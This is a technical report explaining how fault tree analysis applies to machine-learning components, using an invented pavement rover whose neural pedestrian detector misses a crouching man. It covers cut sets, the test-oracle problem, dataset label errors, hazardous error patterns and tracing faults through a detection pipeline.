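# Fault tree analysis of machine-learning components: tracing wrong outputs to their causes without a ground-truth oracle

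## Fault trees, neural networks and the missing oracle

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for finding out how a particular unwanted event in a system can happen. The analyst writes the event at the top of a page, lists its possible direct causes underneath, and does the same for each cause until the causes are simple enough that they don't need to be broken down further. The drawing looks like an upside-down tree with the unwanted event as its root. Engineers have used fault trees for missiles, airliners and nuclear power stations since the 1960s. They now also draw them for systems that include a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules.

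That last step is hard with a neural network. A mechanic can inspect a stuck valve and see that it is broken. But a network that misses a pedestrian in a camera image may be running exactly as it did when it passed its tests, and often nobody is there to notice the miss.

### Events, gates and cut sets

The unwanted event at the root of the tree is the top event. A cause that the analyst does not break down further is a basic event. Gates connect the levels in between. An OR gate produces the event above it if any one of the lower events occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

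Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019), in *Fault Trees from Data*, use a lamp as their example. The lamp fails if the button fails or the battery supply fails, which is an OR gate. The button fails if the operator makes a mistake or the cable breaks, another OR gate. The supply fails only if both batteries are low, which is an AND gate. Tracing the branches down gives three separate ways to end up in the dark: the operator's mistake, the broken cable, or the two low batteries together. Each of these is a minimal cut set, a smallest set of basic events that together bring about the top event. "Smallest" means that nothing in the set is spare: take away one of the low batteries and the lamp still shines. Writing + for OR and · for AND, the whole tree shrinks to one line:

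T = O + K + B₁·B₂

where T is the lamp failing, O the operator's mistake, K the broken cable, and B₁ and B₂ the two low batteries. The sets with a single member deserve attention first, because nothing stands behind them.

All of this works without numbers. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which is NASA's guide to the method, treat a fault tree as a qualitative model that an analyst may go on to quantify. For independent events, meaning events where the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other, the rules are short:

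- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the lamp's failure probabilities are 0.01 for the operator, 0.002 for the cable and 0.05 for each battery. The battery pair then has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the three cut sets add up to 0.0145. The exact answer, which subtracts the overlaps, is 0.01445. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the plain sum the rare event approximation and accept it while the probabilities stay below about 0.1. It errs on the high side, which safety engineers prefer to an underestimate.

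The AND rule is the one that can be badly wrong. Two batteries put in the lamp on the same day and powering the same bulb will probably run down together. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and if the second battery is always low when the first one is, the last factor is 1. The pair then has probability 0.05, twenty times the figure above, and becomes the largest contributor to the probability of the top event.

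Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts drawing a fault tree to "think small", that is, to name only the immediate causes of each event. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. An analyst who jumps straight to a more distant cause, such as the water company shutting off the supply, misses the blocked tap. Stamatelatos and colleagues also want the analyst to write in each event's box both what goes wrong and under which conditions, however long the text becomes.

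The analyst also has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier guide, illustrates the first decision with a desk telephone. An analysis of a bell that is too quiet can stop close to the instrument, but an analysis of static on the line has to include the wires outside. An analyst who wants to calculate a probability should divide the system only as far as parts for which failure data exist.

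A fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought of and judged realistic. Linard and colleagues point out that experts usually build these trees by hand, that industrial trees often have thousands of gates, and that their completeness depends largely on what the experts know. There is no general solution to this incompleteness, and it gets worse when a component is a neural network.

### Bell Laboratories, and the method that runs the other way

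In its guide to fault tree analysis, Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the technique in 1962. Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman, an American intercontinental ballistic missile. Ericson (1999) gives the date as "circa 1961" and names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell as the developers, who created the technique for an Air Force study of the missile's launch control system. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, three trees gave a complete overview of this very complicated weapon. Their top events were an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

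NASA took much longer to adopt fault tree analysis. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, which discouraged the agency from making such calculations until the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and other qualitative methods.

FMEA starts from the parts. For each one, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and works forwards to the effect on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two redundant amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 0.001. They assume that 90% of failures leave an amplifier open, in which case the other keeps working. Another 5% short-circuit it, which makes the whole system fail, and the remaining 5% are of other kinds, which they count as critical to be safe. Each amplifier therefore has two critical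 failure modes, each with a probability of 0.00005, which gives a total of 0.0002 for the pair.

The table has no entry for both amplifiers failing open at once, because an FMEA considers one fault at a time. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.0009 × 0.0009, less than one in a million, which is small enough to ignore. But in a system whose safety rests entirely on redundancy, the combined failure is the one that matters. A fault tree includes it because the analyst starts with the system failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could have caused it.

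The two methods help each other. An FMEA covers parts that a fault tree with one top event would leave out, and an analyst can use it to check a tree for gaps. But Stamatelatos and colleagues insist that combining FMEA tables does not produce a fault tree, because the tables don't show how the causes relate.

### A rover with two channels

One invented example is a small delivery rover that drives along pavements and must brake for pedestrians. It senses them through two channels. In the camera channel, a neural network (the detector) processes each image and reports any pedestrian ahead. The ultrasonic channel emits sound pulses and times the echoes. The rover brakes if either channel reports something in its path.

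The top event is "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". Working back one step at a time, the rover does not brake because no brake command arrives, and no command arrives because neither channel reports anything. This first tree assumes that the controller and the brakes themselves work, an assumption that belongs on the drawing where everyone can see it. What remains is very small:

- Top event: the rover does not brake for a pedestrian in its path
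  - AND gate
    - Basic event C: the camera channel reports nothing while a pedestrian is in the path
    - Basic event U: the ultrasonic channel reports nothing while a pedestrian is in the path

The only minimal cut set is {C, U}. An FMEA of the same rover would list each miss separately and mark it as non-critical because the other channel compensates for it.

Suppose that the camera channel misses with probability 0.02 per encounter and the ultrasonic channel with probability 0.05. These are figures per demand, the kind that engineers use for a relief valve that may fail to lift when the pressure calls for it, as opposed to failure rates per hour. If the two misses are independent, the top event has probability

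P(C and U) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one encounter in a thousand. If heavy rain troubles both channels at once, the true figure is higher.

Kang teaches fault trees for this sort of system in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, a set of slides for a course on machine learning in production. Kang advises students to accept that the AI part will eventually produce wrong outputs and to design the rest of the system so that those outputs do not cause a catastrophe. The rover's AND gate is an attempt to do this. The camera channel remains a basic event with a number attached, which is enough for deciding whether to fit a second sensor. An engineer who wants to know why the camera channel misses people has to analyze what is inside it, which does not much resemble a conventional component such as a valve.

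### Wrong with nothing broken

The detector is a mathematical function f with very many adjustable numbers, called weights and written as w. It takes an image x as a grid of pixel values. In the simplest case, it outputs a single score f(x; w) between 0 and 1, and ordinary code reports a pedestrian if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5.

At the start the weights are random and the scores are useless. Training changes that. Engineers collect a large set of images x₁ to xₙ, people mark each one with the right answer yᵢ (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none), and a program adjusts the weights over and over in small steps so as to reduce the average

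(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

L is the loss, which measures how far the score is from the marked answer. When the average loss stops improving on images held back for checking, the engineers freeze the weights and load them into the rover.

Nobody involved in this procedure writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The engineers choose the images, the loss and the general shape of the function, and training spreads whatever separates a person from a letter box across the weights, in a form that nobody can simply read off. Training also reduces the average loss, so the network can still do badly on any particular image, and a low average is a poor guide to how it will do on images unlike the ones in the collection.

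Suppose nearly all the labelled training images show people walking upright in daylight, and one evening the camera records a man crouching on the pavement to tie his shoe. The network gives the image a score of 0.31 and the camera channel reports nothing, although every part has worked as designed. The lens is clean, the weights in memory are the same as on the day of release, and the program finished without errors. A new computer running the same software would give the image the same score.

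The traditional categories of fault tree analysis don't fit the detector's failure to see this man well. Stamatelatos and colleagues sort component faults into three groups. A primary fault happens under conditions for which the component is qualified, as when a pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a defective weld. A secondary fault happens under conditions that exceed the component's rating. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, typically because of a bad signal from upstream. If the rover's specification allows driving at dusk, the miss looks like a primary fault, but there is no defective part comparable to the weld. And if nobody settled whether the detector must cope with crouching people, it is hard to say which conditions it was qualified for.

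Computer scientists describe how things go wrong as a chain from fault to error to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. For example, a programmer types "less than" instead of "less than or equal" (fault), a running total comes out wrong (error), and a customer receives the wrong bill (failure). The chain also links one level of a system to the next. When the rover's camera channel misses the man, that is a failure of the channel. The false "nothing ahead" it sends is an error in the controller, and this error leads to a failure of the rover only if the ultrasonic channel misses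 him too.

The chain is easy to follow downstream from the detector, but tracing it upstream is a matter of opinion. The fault might be a shortage of crouching people in the training images, some mislabelled images, a threshold set too high, or a specification that omitted posture. The word "adjudged" matters here because the fault in a learned component is often whatever the investigators decide should have been different, and two competent teams could decide differently.

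Fault tree analysts and computer scientists use "fault" and "failure" differently. Stamatelatos and colleagues use "failure" for a basic breakdown of a part and "fault" for the wider class, so a relay closing correctly on a mistaken signal is a fault but not a failure. In the computer scientists' chain, "fault" is the hidden cause and "failure" is the visible result. A word that doesn't imply a breakdown is safer for a learned part, so this report uses "misjudgement" to mean an output of a machine-learning component that is wrong by a stated standard of correctness. The component is the trained model plus the processing directly before and after it, including the code that shrinks the image and the threshold of 0.5.

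### The oracle problem

The story of the crouching man assumes that there was a man, but the rover had only the image and a score of 0.31. It might have had the same image and score if the pavement had been empty.

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct. The term goes back to William Howden's 1978 work. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, observed that testers routinely assume they have an oracle when they do not. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs that people write to find out the answer, and programs that produce more output than anyone could check.

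*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), formally defines a test oracle as a partial function from a test's inputs and observed responses to "true" or "false". The function is partial because it may give no verdict in some cases. The survey also defines a ground truth oracle, an ideal that covers every case and is always right. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour when a ground truth oracle is unavailable, as it nearly always is.

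The rover's detector is non-testable in both of Weyuker's ways. If engineers had a fast, reliable procedure for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, they would install it instead of the detector. A person reviewing recorded images is a decent oracle, but a slow one. At ten images a second, the rover produces 288,000 images in an eight-hour day, and checking them at five seconds each would take 400 hours. So engineers check a sample, and for the rest they look for substitute oracles, which are checks that give partial evidence about correctness when correct answers are not available.

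Some failures can be detected without a special oracle. A crash is wrong for almost any program, and Barr and colleagues class it among the implicit oracles, which require no knowledge of what the program is for. Kang's description of monitors, the parts of a system that watch other parts for errors, shows the limits of this approach. A monitor needs a recognisable sign of error, such as corrupt sensor data or a missing response. If the lidar (a laser range sensor) fails, the vehicle can switch to a lower-quality detector and drive more cautiously. Kang then asks about other machine-learning failures, such as misclassification, but gives no answer on the slide. A simple monitor would not catch a detector that wrongly returns "no pedestrian" on time and in the right format.

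Classical fault tree analysis rarely faced this problem. Stamatelatos and colleagues argue for analysing failures rather than successes partly because people agree about failures more easily. People may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success, but there is little to argue about if it crashes. The same is true of the rover's top event, at least when it ends in a collision, but not of the events one level down. With the figures above and independent channels, the camera channel misses on average 20 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. In 19 of those cases, the ultrasonic channel responds and the rover brakes as it should, so someone watching from the pavement sees normal operation. The redundancy that protects pedestrians therefore also hides nearly all of the detector's misses, and an engineer who waits for visible failures will see only about one in twenty.

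### Was it wrong, and why?

Even a perfect oracle establishes only whether an output was wrong. Suppose a person reviews the evening's recording and marks the image with the score of 0.31 as a missed pedestrian. The miss could have come from a training set without crouching people, a threshold that is too strict, a preprocessing step that trims the bottom of the picture where the man is, or a smear on the lens that has since washed off. Each cause would call for a different repair, but the reviewer's mark is the same for all of them. Collecting more such marks gives a better estimate of how often the detector misses, but does little by itself to identify the cause.

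Analysts can also find a cause before they find any errors. A technician may discover a scratched lens and be quite sure that it harms the detector without knowing which of last week's outputs were wrong because of it, or whether any were.

Fault tree analysis looks for the causes of a failure. It begins by postulating that the top event has occurred, and Stamatelatos and colleagues compare the analyst to Sherlock Holmes, who works back from the evidence to the events that led up to the crime. An engineer investigating a learned component often has to establish first, with different tools, whether the output was wrong at all. Even a confident answer to that question is not evidence about the cause.

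## Defining the top event: what counts as a misjudgement

To find out why the rover's camera channel misses people, an engineer can make the miss the top event of a new tree. This event, "the camera channel reports nothing while a pedestrian is in the path", was basic event C in the earlier tree, where it needed only a probability. It now needs a definition, because everything below it must be a cause of exactly that event, and two engineers who disagree about whether a given image was a miss will draw different trees.

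### One image, four verdicts

Take the evening image of the man crouching to tie his shoe, with its score of 0.31. The engineers can judge the output "no pedestrian" by at least four standards:

- Agreement with a label. Somebody has marked the image, and the output is wrong if it differs from the mark. If the labeller overlooked the man in the dusk, the output was right.
- A written requirement. If the specification only demands detection of pedestrians less than four seconds away, and the man was six seconds away, the output was right again.
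- Expert judgement. Several people study the recording and nearly all of them see a person, so the output was wrong.
- Absence of harm. The ultrasonic channel picked up the man, the rover stopped and nobody got hurt. By this standard there is nothing to explain.

The choice of standard also affects the shape of the tree. If the standard is fallible, some apparent misjudgements come from its errors, and the tree needs a branch for them.

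### Why learned components rarely have requirements

Safety engineers normally start from the written requirement, and a few exist for pedestrian detectors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, requires the recognition component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision of under four seconds. The developers checked the four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example based on distance, in which the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. The guidance adds that a redundant component without machine learning may lower the demands on the machine-learning component. The rover's ultrasonic sensor has this role.

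Requirements like these take work to derive, and they don't cover any miss beyond the four seconds or the 50 metres. Both also rely on the reader to know what counts as a pedestrian.

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, describe the lack of requirements for learned models as a basic difficulty and give two reasons for it. First, a conventional specification lists the conditions under which a part must work, but for a trained model those conditions are only implicit in the training data. Second, the inputs vary widely. Pedestrians, for example, may be young or old and carry bags or umbrellas, and nobody can specify unambiguously which of them the function covers.

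To see how much damage this does, Kuwajima and colleagues went through SQuaRE, an international standard for software quality. They checked 366 of its measurable quantities against four weaknesses of learned models: missing requirements, missing design specifications, poor robustness and poor interpretability. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused trouble. But they include the standard's measure of functional correctness,

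X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. "Detects pedestrians" might be one function or several hundred, depending on whether a pedestrian with an umbrella counts separately. Neither A nor B is then a number that anyone can count.

Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirement. Engineers would decide which conditions the data should cover and in what proportions, then collect images to match. Developers more commonly split one collection into training and test images, so the two sets resemble each other but may not resemble the street. An earlier paper, *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018), gives a sample requirement. It specifies that 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The model must recognise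 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a rainy night.

The sample is only an illustration and would not be adequate for the rover. It has columns for two answers, "pedestrian" and "vehicle", but none for "nothing", the answer that leads to a collision. It also allows one pedestrian in ten to go unrecognised on a fine day, so no single miss can violate it.

### How often the labels are wrong

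If the test data are the requirement, a wrong label is an error in the requirement. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

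Across the ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the algorithm hadn't flagged. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the check. The workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of them. For the rest, they thought that both candidate labels fitted or that neither did, or they could not reach a majority, so about half of the labels that failed had no agreed replacement.

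ImageNet labels name what a picture shows, whereas a rover's detector has to find every person in the picture. The typical labelling error in detection datasets is an object that nobody marked. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowds of annotators relabel four standard datasets, two of them street scenes (Cityscapes and KITTI). Expert reviewers then searched several hundred images from each for visible objects without a label.

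| Collection | Missing from the original labels | Missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

For the KITTI figure, the reviewers counted as missing even the objects that the original labellers had deliberately left unlabelled in regions marked "don't care". Object size matters even more. Penquitt and colleagues compared the two sets of labels directly and found 22,710 objects in KITTI without an original label, but only 961 of these were at least 40 pixels high and recognised by annotators with a probability of at least 0.8.

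Changing the labels greatly changes a detector's apparent quality. Average precision is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scores 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rises from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects. It moves from fourth place to first on KITTI, so Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that rankings remain largely stable across the four collections is hard to accept there. An analyst using the old labels would be looking for the causes of quite different misjudgements from an analyst using the new ones.

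### Asking several people

Expert judgement avoids dependence on a single labeller but requires many more annotations. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-examined the pedestrians in part of KITTI. For each box, eleven annotators answered whether the object was a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing. Boxes that caused disagreement went to more annotators. Multiplying the share of "human" answers by the share of "walking, running or standing" answers gives a soft label, the probability that the box holds a pedestrian. By this standard, between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed label, depending on how small and how doubtful a figure the researchers counted.

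Each box took about 48 answers and 125 seconds of annotators' time. If one in a hundred of the rover's 288,000 daily images contains a person, judging one day's images of people this way would take 100 hours, plus the time needed to find them. Asking only "Is the object a pedestrian?" took about 38 seconds per box but introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues warn that low-quality relabelling can introduce more errors than it removes.

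Even careful annotators answer only the question they are asked. Suppose all eleven agree that the crouching man is human, but only three describe him as walking, running or standing. His soft label is 1 × 3/11 ≈ 0.27, so with a cut-off of 0.5 he does not count as a pedestrian. That is reasonable for KITTI, which has a separate class for people sitting down, but useless for a rover that must not run anyone over. Showing reviewers a suggested answer can also bias them. In the 2026 work, suggesting a class raised its probability by almost 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect in KITTI. Engineers would be wise to hide the detector's output when reviewing the rover's recordings.

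### From harm back to errors

Collisions are easy to recognise but rare. Kuwajima and colleagues cite estimates that proving an automated car safe by road tests alone would take between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of billions of miles. Defining the top event as harm would also exclude the 19 in 20 misses that the rover's ultrasonic sensor compensates for.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses harm differently, to work out which of a component's errors are dangerous. It builds on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about functional insufficiencies (limits of specification or performance in parts that work as built) and the triggering conditions that expose them. STEAM is a model of how errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for applying that model to a particular design.

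The model defines an error in the usual way, as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. Which of these adjectives applies depends on the component. Perception has a ground truth, such as whether a man was on the pavement, but prediction and planning do not. If the rover's software gives a pedestrian an 80% chance of staying on the kerb and she steps off, that does not make the prediction wrong. Ruling out the step would have been wrong, because a prediction should cover the plausible futures. For planning, engineers can only assess how good a plan is or how far it departs from a chosen policy. A top event about a prediction or planning component therefore has to name the range of futures or the policy it uses as its standard.

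STEAM also considers how long errors last. A detector that misses an obstacle in one image may delay the braking for a moment, and slightly harder braking afterwards makes up for it. If the misses continue, the vehicle eventually cannot brake hard enough to avoid the obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the term "hazardous error pattern" for a description of how large errors must be, and how long they must last, to cause dangerous behaviour. An example is "the detector misses the obstacle for at least two seconds in total during the approach".

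### Nineteen frames out of 150

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car approaches a stationary one at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Gentle braking at 1 m/s² stops it in 15 seconds, after 15²/2 = 112.5 metres, with 5 metres to spare. They divide the 15 seconds into 150 steps. After an interruption, the car brakes harder to compensate, up to 8 m/s².

They calculate that the shortest interruption that can end in contact lasts 1.97 seconds, and school mechanics reproduces this figure. Let the interruption begin at speed v and last τ seconds, during which the car, in the worst case, accelerates at 1 m/s². At the beginning it is v²/2 + 5 metres from the other car. It covers vτ + τ²/2 metres during the interruption, reaches the speed v + τ, and then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. The cars just touch if

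vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

The smallest τ that solves this for any speed is 1.97 seconds, at v of about 2.5 m/s. So the worst moment to briefly lose the brakes is near the end, when the car is slow and close to the obstacle.

At the vehicle level, a collision is possible only if at least 19 of the 150 steps are interrupted, and even then it may not happen. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at a critical moment does the same. Other kinds of error are surprisingly harmless. If the car brakes 14% too weakly throughout the approach, it keeps correcting itself and overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres.

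The next step is to go backwards through the software, asking of each part which inputs would make it produce the dangerous output. The complete set of such inputs is the weakest precondition, "weakest" because it demands no more than necessary. The planner is easy: it fails to brake in exactly those steps in which it receives no obstacle. It gets its obstacles from a tracker, a program that keeps a known object alive through a few missed detections. The exact sequences of misses that defeat the tracker are awkward to describe, but the tracker never adds misses of its own. For it to lose the obstacle in 19 steps, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima put these patterns into a fault tree as its nodes:

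- Top event: the car fails to brake in 19 or more of 150 steps
  - Cause: the tracker reports no obstacle in 19 or more of 150 steps
    - Cause: a sequence of detector misses that the tracker cannot bridge
      - Wider event, always present when that cause is: the detector misses the obstacle in 19 or more of 150 frames

The bottom entry includes some harmless sequences but leaves out no harmful one, so its probability is an upper limit on the probability of each entry above it. If the planner also depends on a second input, such as the measured speed, the tree branches as usual. The backward reasoning stops at the neural network because nobody can describe all the images that would make it miss, so the engineers have to estimate from tests how often the pattern occurs.

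Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator, with settings under which the car normally stops within 56 frames. Their model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe, including 9 that the tracker bridges. They then suppressed detections at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each length of gap. No runs ended in a collision at 23 missed frames, 17% did at 24, and all did at 27. The model errs on the safe side, mainly because it assumes full acceleration whenever braking stops. However, Czarnecki and Kuwajima then use 24 missed frames out of 56 as the dangerous pattern. That threshold comes from the simulator, while the analysis supports only the limit of 16, and 100 runs without a collision at 23 frames are weaker support than a proof.

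The proof is only as reliable as its model, which here assumes exact measurements of speed and distance. The method also needs parts that exchange readable quantities such as "obstacle at 40 metres". Patterns cannot be applied in a system made up mostly of neural networks that pass each other unlabelled numbers.

### Three wordings for the rover

Suppose the rover drives at 1 metre per second, should detect a pedestrian from 4 metres away and needs the last metre to stop. That leaves 3 seconds, or 30 images, to detect the pedestrian. If the rover stops at the first report and stays where it is, the camera's top event could be worded in three ways.

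"The camera channel reports nothing for one image with a pedestrian in the path" is the easiest top event to check. The tree below it is a wide OR gate covering anything that can spoil a single image: an unfamiliar posture, a smear on the lens, a jolt from a kerb, a cyclist passing in front. Most of these causes are harmless, because the next image is fine. This event also no longer fits under the AND gate of the original tree, because even if the ultrasonic sensor detects nothing, the rover still brakes if the camera misses one image but reports the pedestrian a tenth of a second later.

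"The camera channel reports nothing in any of the 30 images" fits there, provided that the ultrasonic channel is silent over the same 3 seconds. The tree now has an AND gate with 30 inputs, but multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. If the detector missed each image independently with a probability of 0.3, it would miss all 30 about twice in 10¹⁶ encounters, whereas the rover's assumed rate is 2 in 100. Nearly all complete misses must therefore have causes that last through the approach. The jolt and the cyclist drop out of the tree, and an OR gate joins the remaining causes, which are the posture, the smear, the trimmed picture and the strict threshold.

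No single recording can establish the event "the camera channel misses more than 2% of pedestrians over 10,000 encounters", so deciding whether it has occurred takes a statistical test. The causes below it in the tree are changes in a whole population, such as an increase in the share of people who are crouching, rather than individuals like the crouching man. Suppose the channel misses 1% of upright people and 40% of crouching ones. If 2.5% of people are crouching, the overall miss rate is just under 2%. If the rover moves to a street with a playground and that share doubles, the rate rises to almost 3%, even though the network and lens are the same.

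The run of 30 images is the right choice for explaining a failure to brake. The box at the top of the tree should also state the standard of correctness, for example, "In all 30 images taken between 4 metres and 1 metre, the camera channel reports nothing, although at least two of three reviewers, who have not seen its output, see a human being in any posture in the rover's path."

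## Drawing the tree: from a wrong output to candidate causes

Once the analyst has worded the top event, they ask what could have directly caused it. *Analyzing Software Safety* (Leveson and Harvey, 1983) describes a method for ordinary software, called software fault trees. The analyst assumes that the program has produced the dangerous output, starts at the statement that produced it, and works backwards through the code, asking at each statement what must have been true just before it ran.

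The code behind the rover's detector is easy to treat this way. One line amounts to "if the score is above 0.5, report a pedestrian, otherwise report nothing". If the detector reported nothing, the score was 0.5 or lower, the line contains a mistake such as a reversed comparison, or the program never reached the line. We can rule out a reversed comparison by reading the line, because we know what it is for.

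One step further back is the statement that calculates the score, f(x; w), and here the recipe stops working. The network consists of layers of small units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron takes the numbers a₁ to aₖ from the layer before and calculates

h = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b)

where b, like the weights, is a number from training. An analyst can trace the crouching man's low score back to particular values of h in the last layer, and those to values in the layer before. The arithmetic is no obstacle. But no document states what h ought to have been for this image, so the analyst never arrives at a value that is wrong. Neither a neuron nor a layer has a requirement that it could violate. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation from Siemens, names the same two obstacles: the specification consists of examples,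 and the model is hard to break down into blocks with a function that people can understand.

The analyst therefore has to divide up the signal's path through the camera channel and the project that produced the weights instead, since both have recognisable parts.

### Following the signal

Consider six statements about a single image:

1. A person is in the rover's path.
2. The raw picture from the camera shows the person.
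3. The picture that the network receives, after shrinking and trimming, still shows the person.
4. The weights, applied to this picture without any computing error, give a score above 0.5.
5. The computer actually arrives at a score above 0.5.
6. The channel reports a pedestrian.

When the channel misses someone, statement 1 is true and statement 6 is false. There must be a last true statement, and the channel lost the person in the step right after it. Six statements leave five such steps, and these are the branches under an OR gate:

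- Scene: the person never shows up in the raw picture, because a parked van hides him or mud covers the lens.
- Preparation: the code that shrinks and trims the picture removes him.
- Mapping: the network receives a good picture, and its weights give a low score.
- Execution: the weights would give a high score, but the computer miscalculates.
- Delivery: the score is high, but later code discards it or the report never leaves the channel.

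This level of the tree is logically exhaustive. The analyst only has to list the stages in order, without thinking of every possible cause, and any forgotten stage is still included in a neighbouring one. However, the rover's top event covers a run of 30 images, so the tree needs one more branch for mixed cases, such as when a cyclist hides the man in the first ten images and the network fails on the other twenty.

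Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, divided a driverless parking system in a similar way. The car violates a safety goal, such as not hitting people, if something goes wrong while it senses, plans or acts. Under sensing, they separate errors about an object's state (its size, position and speed), its existence (such as a missed pedestrian) and its class.

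Following the signal also helps because engineers can often work out what one stage must deliver to the next. A German traffic lane is at least 2.75 metres wide and a vehicle at most 2.5 metres, which leaves 12.5 centimetres on either side. Schönemann and colleagues split this margin equally between the error in the car's own position and the error in the obstacle's position, so each may be at most 6.25 centimetres. Engineers can't calculate a permitted error for the fortieth layer of a network in this way. Schönemann and colleagues admit that dividing the system into sensing, planning and acting doesn't suit every safety goal. Communication between the car and the car park, for example, doesn't follow that pattern.

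The six statements need a verdict at every stage, and the choice of standard again affects the result. If reviewers use only the rover's own pictures to decide whether a person was in the path, they will never find a case for the scene branch, because they can't see a man behind a van either. They need a second recording, such as one from a camera on a lamp post.

The threshold raises a similar problem. The crouching man scores 0.31, which puts his case in the mapping branch because statement 4 requires a score above 0.5. But if the same pavement scores 0.04 when empty, the network has clearly responded to something, and the analyst could equally well word statements 4 and 5 as "the score is well above that of the empty pavement". Both statements are then true, and the channel failed at the threshold, which is part of delivery. Either wording is acceptable, but the analyst has to choose one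 before sorting any cases.

The branch also does not always show what to repair. If the trimming cuts off the man's legs but reviewers can still recognise him, statement 3 is true and the case goes under mapping, even though the untrimmed picture might have scored 0.6. To find out, an engineer needs to run a replacement test, which repeats the case with the untrimmed picture and everything else unchanged.

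### When the computer miscalculates

The execution branch most resembles a conventional fault tree. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip a bit, and engineers can imitate this by flipping bits on purpose.

In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers, flipping one random bit per run in the output of one layer. Between 96% and 99% of the flips left the predicted class unchanged. They counted a changed prediction as dangerous if the mistake would matter for a self-driving car. Mistaking a bus for a taxi would not, since the car brakes for both, but mistaking a bus for an albatross would. On ImageNet, 26% of the changed predictions were dangerous, 4.1 times the share among the classifiers' ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, 37% were dangerous, 2.3 times the share among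 ordinary mistakes.

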